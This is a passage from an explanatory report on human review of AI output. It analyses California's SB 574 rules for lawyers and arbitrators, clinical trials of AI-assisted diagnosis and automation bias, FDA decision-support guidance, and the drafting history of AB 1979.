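The change from "the attorney" to "an attorney" helps a partner who relies on an associate. More than one lawyer can be responsible for a filing, and the clause now appears to require only one of them to verify the citations. An associate who signs the brief alongside the partner should qualify. It is less clear whether an associate who did the research but is not named on the filing is "responsible for submitting" it. The committee's phrase about attorneys under supervision would have settled the question in the partner's favour. Without it, an opponent can argue that such an associate's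 check doesn't count. It is safer for the associate who checks the citations to sign the brief too. A paralegal can help with the work, but their check alone cannot satisfy the clause.

The drawback of dropping "read" is that a lawyer might now claim to have verified a citation by confirming in a database that the case exists. That check would catch a wholly invented case, but it would miss a real case that doesn't support the point, or an invented quotation attributed to a real case, which is the sort of error *Noland* was largely about. A lawyer might even rely on a citation-checking program's report, which would bring automation bias into the step meant to guard against it. The better reading is that verifying a citation includes confirming that the source supports the point, which for a case usually means reading at least the relevant passage.

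The legislative record partly supports that interpretation but is inconsistent. In their 31 August analysis, written after the word "read" had been removed, Senate staff still described the clause as requiring attorneys to have "personally read and verified" each citation. A court could treat this as evidence that legislators expected lawyers to keep reading cases, or it could treat the deletion as deliberate and the analysis as out of date.

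Judges may fine attorneys and firms for a breach, and a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. Clients who have a lawyer do not pay monetary sanctions for an unverified citation. An attorney can avoid sanctions under Section 128.7 by withdrawing or correcting the paper within 21 days of a formal challenge. The section does not apply to discovery requests, responses and motions, so the discovery rules still govern a lawyer's certification of a document production. Read literally, this exclusion would also exempt motions to compel documents, which often cite cases, from the citation clause. A lawyer who used AI to write such a motion would still have a duty to take reasonable steps.

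### The stricter rule for arbitrators

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a neutral private person, instead of a court, decide their dispute. SB 574 forbids an arbitrator from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. An arbitrator also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment.

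The words "any part" make this rule stricter than the one for attorneys, because an arbitrator can break it while still making the final decision. An attorney may ask AI for an argument, evaluate it and adopt it. But an arbitrator who asks AI which side's witness is more credible and adopts the answer has arguably delegated part of the decision, even though she signs the award.

Under earlier versions of the bill, arbitrators would have had to avoid giving AI any task that could influence a procedural or substantive decision, which might have ruled out even a summary of the evidence. The August amendments removed that provision, so arbitrators can probably still use AI to organise or summarise a record. But a bad summary can influence the result as much as bad advice, and the new section doesn't require an arbitrator to compare the summary with the evidence.

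An obvious target of the rule is the AI arbitrator announced in September 2025 by the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private arbitrations. It is for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, and both sides have to opt in. The system, trained on more than 1,500 past decisions, evaluates the merits of the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the reasoning, revises it if necessary and finalises the decision.

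The AAA's system, as announced, looks hard to reconcile with the ban, because evaluating the merits is the central part of an arbitrator's decision and the act makes no exception for parties who consent. The AAA can argue that its system only makes recommendations, since no award takes effect until a person approves it. It opposed the bill, warning that poorly calibrated safeguards could impede responsible new technology.

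The parties' consent is the strongest argument against the ban. Two companies with a small construction dispute may prefer a fast, cheap answer with light human review, and the decision mainly affects them. The case for the ban is stronger where a consumer or employee had no real choice about arbitration, but the act applies equally to both situations.

Federal law may also limit the ban. The Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that interfere with arbitration agreements or single them out for worse treatment. In January, staff of the state Senate's judiciary committee concluded that the Act should not override SB 574 because the bill regulates the use of AI, not the arbitration of claims. That reasoning is less convincing when a contract specifically provides for an AI arbitrator.

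The section on arbitrators states no penalty, so its enforcement is uncertain. A losing party would probably ask a court to set the award aside. The act also creates a complaint procedure for arbitrators and mediators certified by the State Bar, but certification is voluntary and the programme had not started by August 2026.

### Whether existing rules were enough

Courts punished invented citations before SB 574. Castel imposed sanctions in *Mata* without an AI statute, and section 128.7 already required attorneys to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that their legal arguments had a basis in law. Farella Braun + Martel observed that courts routinely sanction attorneys who sign filings citing AI-invented cases. On this view, SB 574 mostly restates existing duties.

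The objection is right about much of the act. The duties to verify output and protect confidences closely follow lawyers' existing duties of competence, candour and confidentiality. Adams and colleagues think it is useful to restate them in statute because this gives clearer means of enforcement, but it's unlikely that many lawyers cited fake cases because they thought the old rules allowed it.

Under the older certification, a partner could argue that trusting an experienced associate was a reasonable inquiry. The new citation clause has no reasonableness test. A filing breaches it if no responsible attorney verified the citation, and a judge need not decide whether the partner's trust was reasonable. The disclosure duty and the ban for arbitrators are also substantially new.

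No one knows whether any of this will reduce the number of fake citations. The 1,641 decisions accumulated despite widely reported fines, which suggests that the threat of punishment has limited effect on lawyers who are rushed or, like the one in *Noland*, unaware of the risk. A new clause won't help lawyers who never hear of it, but it may help more through firms, which share responsibility for violations and can refuse to file a brief until someone has recorded a citation check.

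### What disclosure tells a court

Umberg told an Assembly committee that he wanted transparency about how AI is implemented in the courts, according to Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in assembly committee*. But disclosures become less informative as AI use becomes more common.

Suppose that one filing in 1,000 contains an invented citation and that every such filing discloses AI use. If only 10% of all filings carry a disclosure, 1% of those contain an invented citation, which is ten times the average rate. A judge's staff might reasonably check them first. If 90% of filings carry a disclosure, the rate among them is about 0.11%, barely above the average of 0.1%. Both figures are probably too high, because a lawyer too careless to check citations may also forget to disclose AI use.

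The duty to disclose could still affect what lawyers do before filing. The Mondaq commentary treats disclosure as an extra checkpoint, where a firm records how it used AI and prompts someone to check the output. Concealing AI use is also a separate breach, which may be easier to prove than a failure to take reasonable steps. But once every filing carries the same disclosure sentence, lawyers may add it automatically.

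A more specific disclosure would be more useful. A judge would know where to look after reading "AI suggested the cases in part two, and an attorney read each of them," but not after reading "AI assisted with this filing." The act doesn't specify the form of disclosure, so courts could ask for that detail.

SB 574 does not require judges to disclose that AI helped write a ruling. The June version would have required them to disclose whether they or their staff had relied on generative AI in preparing one. The legislature replaced this requirement with an instruction to the Judicial Council, the courts' rule-making body, to revisit its advisory standard on judges' use of AI. The Los Angeles County Superior Court, where lawyers will have to disclose from January when AI helped write their motions, is testing an AI clerk for its judges.

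## Diagnosis support: what happens when doctors review AI findings

A radiologist who reviews an AI finding on a mammogram has to judge the image herself, because she can't look up the answer the way a lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists. If she wrongly clears the image, she may not find out until the patient develops symptoms a year later. Researchers studying how well doctors check AI therefore either follow patients for years or test doctors on cases with known answers.

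### AI as one of two readers

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Lund University points out that these specialists are in short supply.

The simplest way to save radiologists' time is to let software replace one of the two readers. Karin Dembrower and colleagues tested this in Stockholm in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, published in 2023. Two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on the same images. One radiologist plus AI led to the detection of 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists.

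If a radiologist or the software flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back for tests. A radiologist also read every mammogram that the software rated as normal, so a person made the final decision for every woman.

### Sorting mammograms in the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. The software gave every mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. Mammograms with the highest scores went to two radiologists and the rest to one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this arrangement or to standard double reading without AI.

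According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier analyses of the trial reported 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected. When two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, 100 women require 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves 112 readings, which implies that about 12 of every 100 women had two readers and 88 had one.

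Screening also finds slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, so detecting more cancers is not clearly a benefit. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference is about 11 cancers between two groups of roughly 53,000 women each.

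The researchers set out to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI, and narrowly did so. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, meaning that equal shares of healthy women received a correct all-clear.

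At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports using fewer human readers but provides little evidence about using none. The software made one decision without human approval, which was whether a second radiologist would read the mammogram. If a mammogram showing cancer got a low risk score, only one radiologist had a chance to spot it instead of two. The results suggest either that few cancers were missed this way or that the software's marks helped the remaining radiologist enough to compensate. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because the software both sorted and marked the same women's mammograms.

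### Retinal screening without a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Patients need regular screening because treatment works best before they notice symptoms. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen for the condition without a doctor interpreting the images. A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs both eyes. If the photographs are good enough, the software gives one of two results: see an eye specialist, or repeat the test in 12 months.

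Michael Abràmoff, founder of the company behind the software, published the main trial with colleagues in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with an expert reading centre's grades. The software detected about 87% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 91% of those without it.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients and 100 have the disease. At those rates, the software refers 87 of them, along with about 81 healthy patients. An eye specialist examines everyone referred and can correct the 81 false alarms. Nobody examines the other 832, who are told to come back in a year, although 13 of them have the disease. The software therefore makes the final decision only on negative results, just as document review software does for the documents it discards. Missing 13 patients may still be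 better than the alternative, because many people with diabetes never see a specialist for an annual exam.

A primary care doctor who cannot interpret retinal photographs cannot vouch for the result. The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, has said that it accepts liability for the software's diagnosis when a clinic uses it as the label directs, and it carries malpractice insurance. Since 2019 the American Medical Association (AMA) has held that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses. The company's promise would presumably not protect a clinic that tested a patient outside the authorised group or failed to pass on a referral.

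### Doctors who see wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a well-known earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

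More recent trials have tested advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included evaluating their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half had access to the original recommendations, while the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

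| Average over six cases | Original advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If those errors had no effect on the other three cases, they lowered the reasoning score on the affected cases by about 28 points, roughly twice the average loss across all six.

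But this may overstate the harm, because the trial had no group without AI. The comparison therefore counts diagnoses that physicians would have missed on their own as harm from the bad advice. The trial also can't show how much the course helped, since everyone took it, but 20 hours of training clearly did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice.

Warnings beside AI recommendations may help physicians more than training beforehand. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic-light rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9).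 The method depends on the other models noticing errors, so it would probably fail when all the models make the same mistake.

Experience also helps, though how much varies between studies. In an August 2026 study in Nature Medicine, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. But even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

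That finding suggests a simple safeguard, making doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but the evidence for it is mixed. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 American physicians, who saw a customised GPT-4's analysis either before or after giving their own answer. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better on final diagnosis and next steps. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 clinical studies, likewise found more benefit when clinicians saw the case and the AI output together.

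These results are compatible if the order mainly changes how much the AI influences doctors. Early advice would then help when it is right and hurt when it is wrong, so a hospital would need to know how often its system is wrong before choosing an order.

Asking the AI second also lets the doctor's diagnoses influence its answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who went first gave the system their diagnoses along with the case. The AI's list, which was meant to be independent, then contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A second opinion is much less useful if the person giving it has read the first, and the remedy is to have the software finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

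Experiments with planted errors show how doctors respond to bad advice, but they exaggerate how often doctors receive it. In the experiments above, 30% to 50% of the advice was wrong. Chanda and colleagues tested a dermatology program without planting errors. After seeing its advice, physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, the AI was wrong in only about 2% of readings, and accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 of 5,264 readings.

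There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments of their patients. A classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how those doctors would respond to a wrong assessment. Only a trial that tracks the chatbot's errors could measure that.

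### When AI alone scores higher

A rule that a doctor must make the final decision assumes that her review removes more errors than it adds. Several trials raise doubts about this. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians up to six written cases. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Everett and colleagues later used the same cases and scoring scheme with their customised system, which compared the physician's analysis with its own and criticised both.

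| Diagnostic score | Usual resources | Physician with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (means) | 75% | 82% (AI second), 85% (AI first) | 87% |

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that the two-point gain from access to the model in the 2024 trial was not statistically significant. Physicians barely benefited from the model, even though it did far better than they did. However, the trial tested access to a chatbot, which physicians could use badly or ignore. It did not test how physicians review a diagnosis that the AI has already made.

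The 2026 trial came closer to testing how physicians review AI findings, and most of the gap between AI alone and physicians using it disappeared. AI alone still had the highest average score, but the difference was not statistically significant. When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores on final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Better software design evidently prevents much of the loss that occurs when physicians use AI badly. On this evidence, though, physicians did not raise the average score above what the AI achieved alone.

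*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result for treatment. In a randomised trial of patient management, physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher than those who didn't but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

Doctors can also trust AI too little. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI model separated healthy from diseased patients better than 78% of them, yet showing them its output did not improve their performance on average. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the lead researcher, Pranav Rajpurkar, attributes this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's output less weight than it deserved. He proposes letting AI read the cases where its confidence is high, giving doctors the rest, and showing them AI advice only when they are unsure. That would be a form of exception review, with the software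 making the final decision on the high-confidence cases.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) summarises the broadest evidence, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Across 74 studies, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

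The August 2026 JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* applied that pattern to medicine. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that AI alone is likely to provide better care in "cognitive" functions, such as diagnosis and choosing treatment. They predicted that it could be ready for some, perhaps many, clinical workflows by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that co-author Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI company run by co-author Neal Khosla. It also notes that at least 20 of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis were in medicine.

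### What written cases leave out

Most of these comparisons use written cases, which typically list the patient's symptoms, examination findings and test results. A doctor has already decided what to ask, examined the patient and left out most of what didn't matter. A model that scores 92% on such summaries might do much worse with a frightened patient who forgets to mention a medicine. Doctors who gather the information therefore influence the result, even if the software makes the diagnosis.

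Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study of emergency patients that only partly answers this objection. The model outperformed a large group of physicians, but it worked from text alone, while doctors at the bedside also use images, sounds and a patient's behaviour. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a BMJ comment, accepts that AI alone can outperform doctors using the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but says such studies don't capture the breadth and depth of practice.

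The objection is getting weaker when it comes to talking with patients. The JAMA essay cites a comparison of 159 simulated consultations in which physicians judged how well Google's AMIE system and human doctors elicited patients' complaints. They rated AMIE favourably in 97% of cases and the doctors in 50%, Medical Economics reports. These were still simulations, and AMIE could not listen to a chest or press on an abdomen. But a hospital could in principle have a nurse examine the patient and let the software make the diagnosis, so the need for a physical examination does not show that a doctor has to make the final decision.

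In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution for a different reason, medicine's long experience with quality improvement. Researchers in that field measure patients' outcomes separately from the process of care. A diagnostic score measures the process, and a more accurate diagnosis won't help a patient who doesn't trust it enough to start treatment. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, appealed to patients' preferences in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), asking whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many would not, but their preference isn't evidence of whether doctors or language models make fewer mistakes.

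A stronger argument for human involvement is that doctors and models tend to miss different things. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study of more than 2,000 written cases, using 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians and further lists from five language models. When the researchers combined the lists by a fixed method, groups that included both doctors and models did better than individual doctors, single models, and groups made up only of doctors or only of models.

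So doctors can contribute even when the AI is better on average. But no doctor in this study reviewed the AI's answer and had the last word. The method combined each contribution into a joint answer, which avoids both trusting the AI too much and ignoring it. The result supports keeping doctors' independent opinions in the process, but gives little support to letting one doctor overrule everything else.

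### Loss of skill

Human review works only while the reviewer can do the task, and relying on AI may erode that ability. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. They studied four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

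Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without the software, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients (145 of 648). The drop of six percentage points is large for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

However, the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes at the centres, such as in the mix of patients or the workload, could have contributed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully once they were used to a program that did some of the searching. Missed adenomas would be just as harmful to patients in that case, but the habit would be easier to reverse than a loss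 of skill.

If the decline is real, it changes how hospitals should interpret studies of human review, because nearly all of them measure doctors who learned to diagnose without AI. A reviewer who catches 80% of the software's errors this year may catch fewer after five years of agreeing with it, and a trainee who has always had the software may never reach 80%. Regular sessions without AI would give doctors some practice and show whether detection was falling, but some patients would miss out on the software's help.

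### The FDA's test of independent review

American device law also relies on the doctor's ability to check. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in January, explains how it interprets them:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
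2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, individual test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional and does not replace or direct her judgment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads mammograms or retinal photographs fails the first criterion and remains a device, however clear the explanation of its output. A program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed diagnosis may be exempt, but it becomes a device if it also analyses the image.

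The fourth criterion causes most of the difficulty. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it did in clinical studies. The output should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, both because of automation bias and because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the output. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can therefore be exempt, while one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours cannot. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't said how urgent a decision must be to count as "time-critical".

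Software previously had to offer a list of options to be exempt from device rules, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. In its new guidance, the FDA says it will not enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This spares doctors a list padded with implausible alternatives, but it also removes a prompt to consider other diagnoses. The developer also has to judge in advance when only one answer is appropriate.

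The fourth criterion concerns what the software allows doctors to do, so the developer keeps its exemption even if a doctor never opens the explanation. An explanation also doesn't guarantee better judgment. The FDA wants doctors to have information such as sources, but the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues resisted wrong answers less often when a source seemed to support those answers. According to the guidance, some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion. A useful test would include wrong recommendations and count how many doctors reject them.

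Software that fails the criteria falls under the FDA's device rules, but the FDA can still authorise it to work without a doctor approving each result, as it did with the retinal system. A chatbot that suggests diagnoses from written notes can reach hospitals without FDA review of its accuracy, on the theory that a doctor can check it. Whether she has the time and freedom to do so depends largely on her employer, and California's AB 1979 requires the employer to preserve her independent judgment.

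## Clinical judgment in California: AB 1979

California's AB 1979 requires health care employers to leave clinicians free to disagree with AI. The bill began in March 2026 as a near-total ban on AI in clinical work. Assembly Member Mia Bonta wrote it, and the California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored it. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. The act sets no start date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's general rule.

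The duty applies to hospitals and other health facilities, licensed clinics, and the offices of physicians in solo or group practice. Legislators rewrote the main requirement four times between March and July. The March wording below comes from the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), and the other versions come from the bill's history on CalMatters.

| Version | What the institution had to do |
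| --- | --- |
| 19 March | Not use AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment |
| 9 April | Not use AI to replace that judgment |
| 23 April | Ensure that no clinical decision is based solely on AI output, and that a licensed professional exercises independent judgment when approving a decision based on it |
| June | Ensure that no clinical decision is based solely on AI output, and that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgment when approving one |
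| 2 July, and the enacted law | Take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgment whenever AI output informs a patient's care |

### Sixty approvals in an hour

Suppose a clinic's software drafts treatment recommendations and a doctor approves 60 of them in an hour without changing any. She averages one minute on each, including the time to open the patient's record.

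Under the March version, the clinic would have broken the law the first time its software recommended a treatment. Choosing a treatment requires professional judgment, and the ban covered any use of AI in such an activity. The doctor's speed made no difference, so an investigator would only have needed to show that the clinic used the software. The rule would have been easy to enforce, but it would also have banned the tool even if a doctor spent an hour checking its suggestions.

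Under the 9 April version, the case would have depended on whether the software had replaced the doctor's judgment. The clinic could have argued that each of her 60 approvals was a judgment. An opponent would have answered that nobody can weigh a treatment in a minute. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the early versions never defined "professional judgment", so a court would have had little guidance.

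The doctor's behaviour mattered most under the 23 April version. If she approved the drafts unread, the clinic had breached both halves of the rule. A quick look at each record might have given her decisions a basis besides the software, but it would hardly count as independent judgment. The clinic would have been in breach even if it had told her to take her time, because the rule required it to "ensure" the result.

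The software's logs would be the best evidence. They can show how long each draft was open, whether the doctor looked at the patient's record, and how often she changed anything. One hour of logs proves little, though. If 5% of the drafts are wrong and a careful doctor would catch half of those, she would have about a 22% chance of finding nothing to change in an hour of 60 drafts. Over ten such hours, the chance falls to about one in four million.

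In June, legislators replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise". The doctor's failure to think independently was then no longer a breach in itself, but if she read nothing, the clinic would still have breached the ban on decisions based solely on AI. The July amendments removed that ban as well.

Under the enacted law, the same 60 approvals may be lawful. The clinic has probably taken reasonable steps if it gave the doctor enough time and she rushed to leave early, but probably not if it required 60 approvals an hour, because she could not have exercised independent judgment at that pace. The relevant evidence is now about working conditions, such as productivity targets, staffing, messages that discourage overrides, and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the software. Logs still help when they cover the whole staff. One doctor who never changes a draft may be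 careless, but if none of 40 doctors ever does, the clinic's conditions are a likely cause.

The act doesn't define "reasonable steps". The four conditions the EDPS adopts for effective oversight would be a sensible starting point, since a doctor without the technical means, information or authority to reject a draft can't really exercise judgment. But the act doesn't mention time limits, training or override rates, and a clinic could argue that a written policy and a working "reject" button are enough.

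The Medical Board of California says that physicians must meet the standard of care whatever tools they use, and that state law requires an appropriate prior examination and a medical indication before they prescribe. If some of the 60 recommendations were for medicines and no one had examined the patients, the doctor herself could face discipline even without AB 1979.

### Functions that AI may not perform

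The July amendments weakened the duty to protect judgment but added a ban on using AI to "independently perform" any clinical function reserved by law for licence holders. The enacted text on GovBuddy also keeps an older ban on using AI to direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in performing such functions.

The ban on directing staff prevents hospitals from saving money by using software to guide unlicensed staff through work that requires a licence. Without it, a hospital could give a medical assistant a tablet that shows her which questions to ask, what the answers mean and whether the patient is well enough to go home. She would then be assessing the patient, which is a nurse's or doctor's job, and relying on the software for the expertise she lacks. The software may still direct her in work that needs no licence. It may also direct a nurse, who has a licence, as long as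 the hospital protects the nurse's ability to disagree.

Neither ban lists the functions it covers, so its reach depends on the laws that define each profession's scope of practice. The Assembly Committee on Health's analysis describes products that operate close to the limits of that scope, such as voice agents from the company Hippocratic AI that talk patients through starting dialysis or advise them about a chronic illness. Under these bans, a clinic may leave such a task to the agent unless the task requires a licence.

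The 60 approvals raise the question of what "independently" means. The clinic would argue that its software cannot act independently if nothing happens until a doctor clicks. But if she clicks without reading, the software has in effect chosen the treatment, which the EDPS calls quasi-automation. I think most courts would hesitate to call this acting independently, because doing so would restore part of the rule about decisions based solely on AI that legislators considered and deleted in July.

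It is less clear how AB 1979 applies to the retinal screening software that the FDA authorised to work without a doctor. The Medical Board's position is that AI may not practise medicine, which includes diagnosing a patient. If so, a literal reading of AB 1979 would stop Californian clinics from using the software as the FDA authorised. A clinic could reply that the software's result is like a laboratory test result, and that the doctor who ordered the screening makes the diagnosis. The act has no exception for FDA-authorised devices, so a licensing board or a court may have to decide.

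**Exemptions.** The rules do not apply to automated systems for documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment. Examples in the act are appointment reminders, notices that a health record has changed, and help for patients looking for information. Trainees may use AI in a supervised course of study. An AI scribe that transcribes a consultation is probably exempt, but one that adds a proposed diagnosis to the note probably is not.

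The definition of a clinical decision support system also narrowed in August to cover only AI systems that aid decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. The July text had included simpler statistical tools too. The definition excludes booking, payment and patient education as long as they don't require a licence.

Retail pharmacies and insurers are outside the act altogether because they are not on the list of institutions. A company that offers a health chatbot directly to consumers must follow the state's medical confidentiality law under another part of AB 1979, but the rules on professional judgment don't apply to it.

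### Enforcement

Under the April version of the bill, a violation could have counted as unfair competition, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 each, according to the Medical Board of California. If a court had treated each of the 60 approvals as a violation, the clinic could have owed up to $150,000 for that hour. Earlier versions also exposed facilities and clinics to misdemeanour charges, with fines of up to $1,000 or up to 180 days in jail.

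The July text dropped the reference to unfair competition and linked violations by facilities and clinics to other parts of their licensing laws. On 20 August the Senate removed those links and moved the section from the Health and Safety Code, which governs hospitals and clinics, to the Business and Professions Code.

The remaining enforcement provisions are aimed mainly at individuals. A physician who violates the section answers to the Medical Board or the Osteopathic Medical Board. A licensing board can also ask a court for an injunction, but only to the extent that the violation amounts to practising without a licence. Boards and agencies keep their other existing powers.

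This fits the duty badly. If a clinic demands 60 approvals an hour, the clinic is in breach, but the Medical Board licenses only doctors. The board might still seek an injunction against the quota, because it has long advised that lay managers who decide how many patients a doctor must see in a given time are practising medicine without a licence. Prosecutors might also use the unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices in general, even though AB 1979 no longer mentions it. Neither route is certain, and a hospital's lawyers would argue that the August deletions show the legislature wanted milder enforcement.

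Licensing boards may also struggle to find violations. Most of the health boards told the state to expect more complaints, but they couldn't estimate how many because there is no data on how often violations occur. A patient rarely knows that software drafted her treatment plan or how long her doctor looked at it. Complaints will more likely come from staff, so it matters whether they can speak up safely. A companion bill, AB 2575, deals with retaliation and who is to blame when a clinician fails to override the software.

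### What nurses, hospitals and physicians wanted

The nurses' association objected to the idea of a "human in the loop", in which AI makes the substantive decisions and a clinician only supervises or signs off. It wanted a "human in command", in which the licensed professional still makes the decisions. Nurses reported that AI-generated handoff reports were sometimes inaccurate or incomplete, and that correcting them took time away from patients. The California Federation of Labor Unions added that an AI system is not licensed and that no board can discipline it for a mistake.

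The enacted law falls short of the association's own standard. A clinic where software drafts every treatment and a doctor signs off has a human in the loop and may operate lawfully. The association still welcomed the law. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* presents AB 1979 as ensuring that health care entities cannot use AI to replace clinical judgment. In the same release, Bonta describes it more accurately as ensuring that professionals "retain the ability" to exercise judgment.

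Bonta's evidence also supports a stronger law than the one she got. She cited a 2023 experiment in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they received advice from a systematically biased model. AB 1979 now protects only a clinician's freedom to reject such advice, which the clinicians in the experiment already had.

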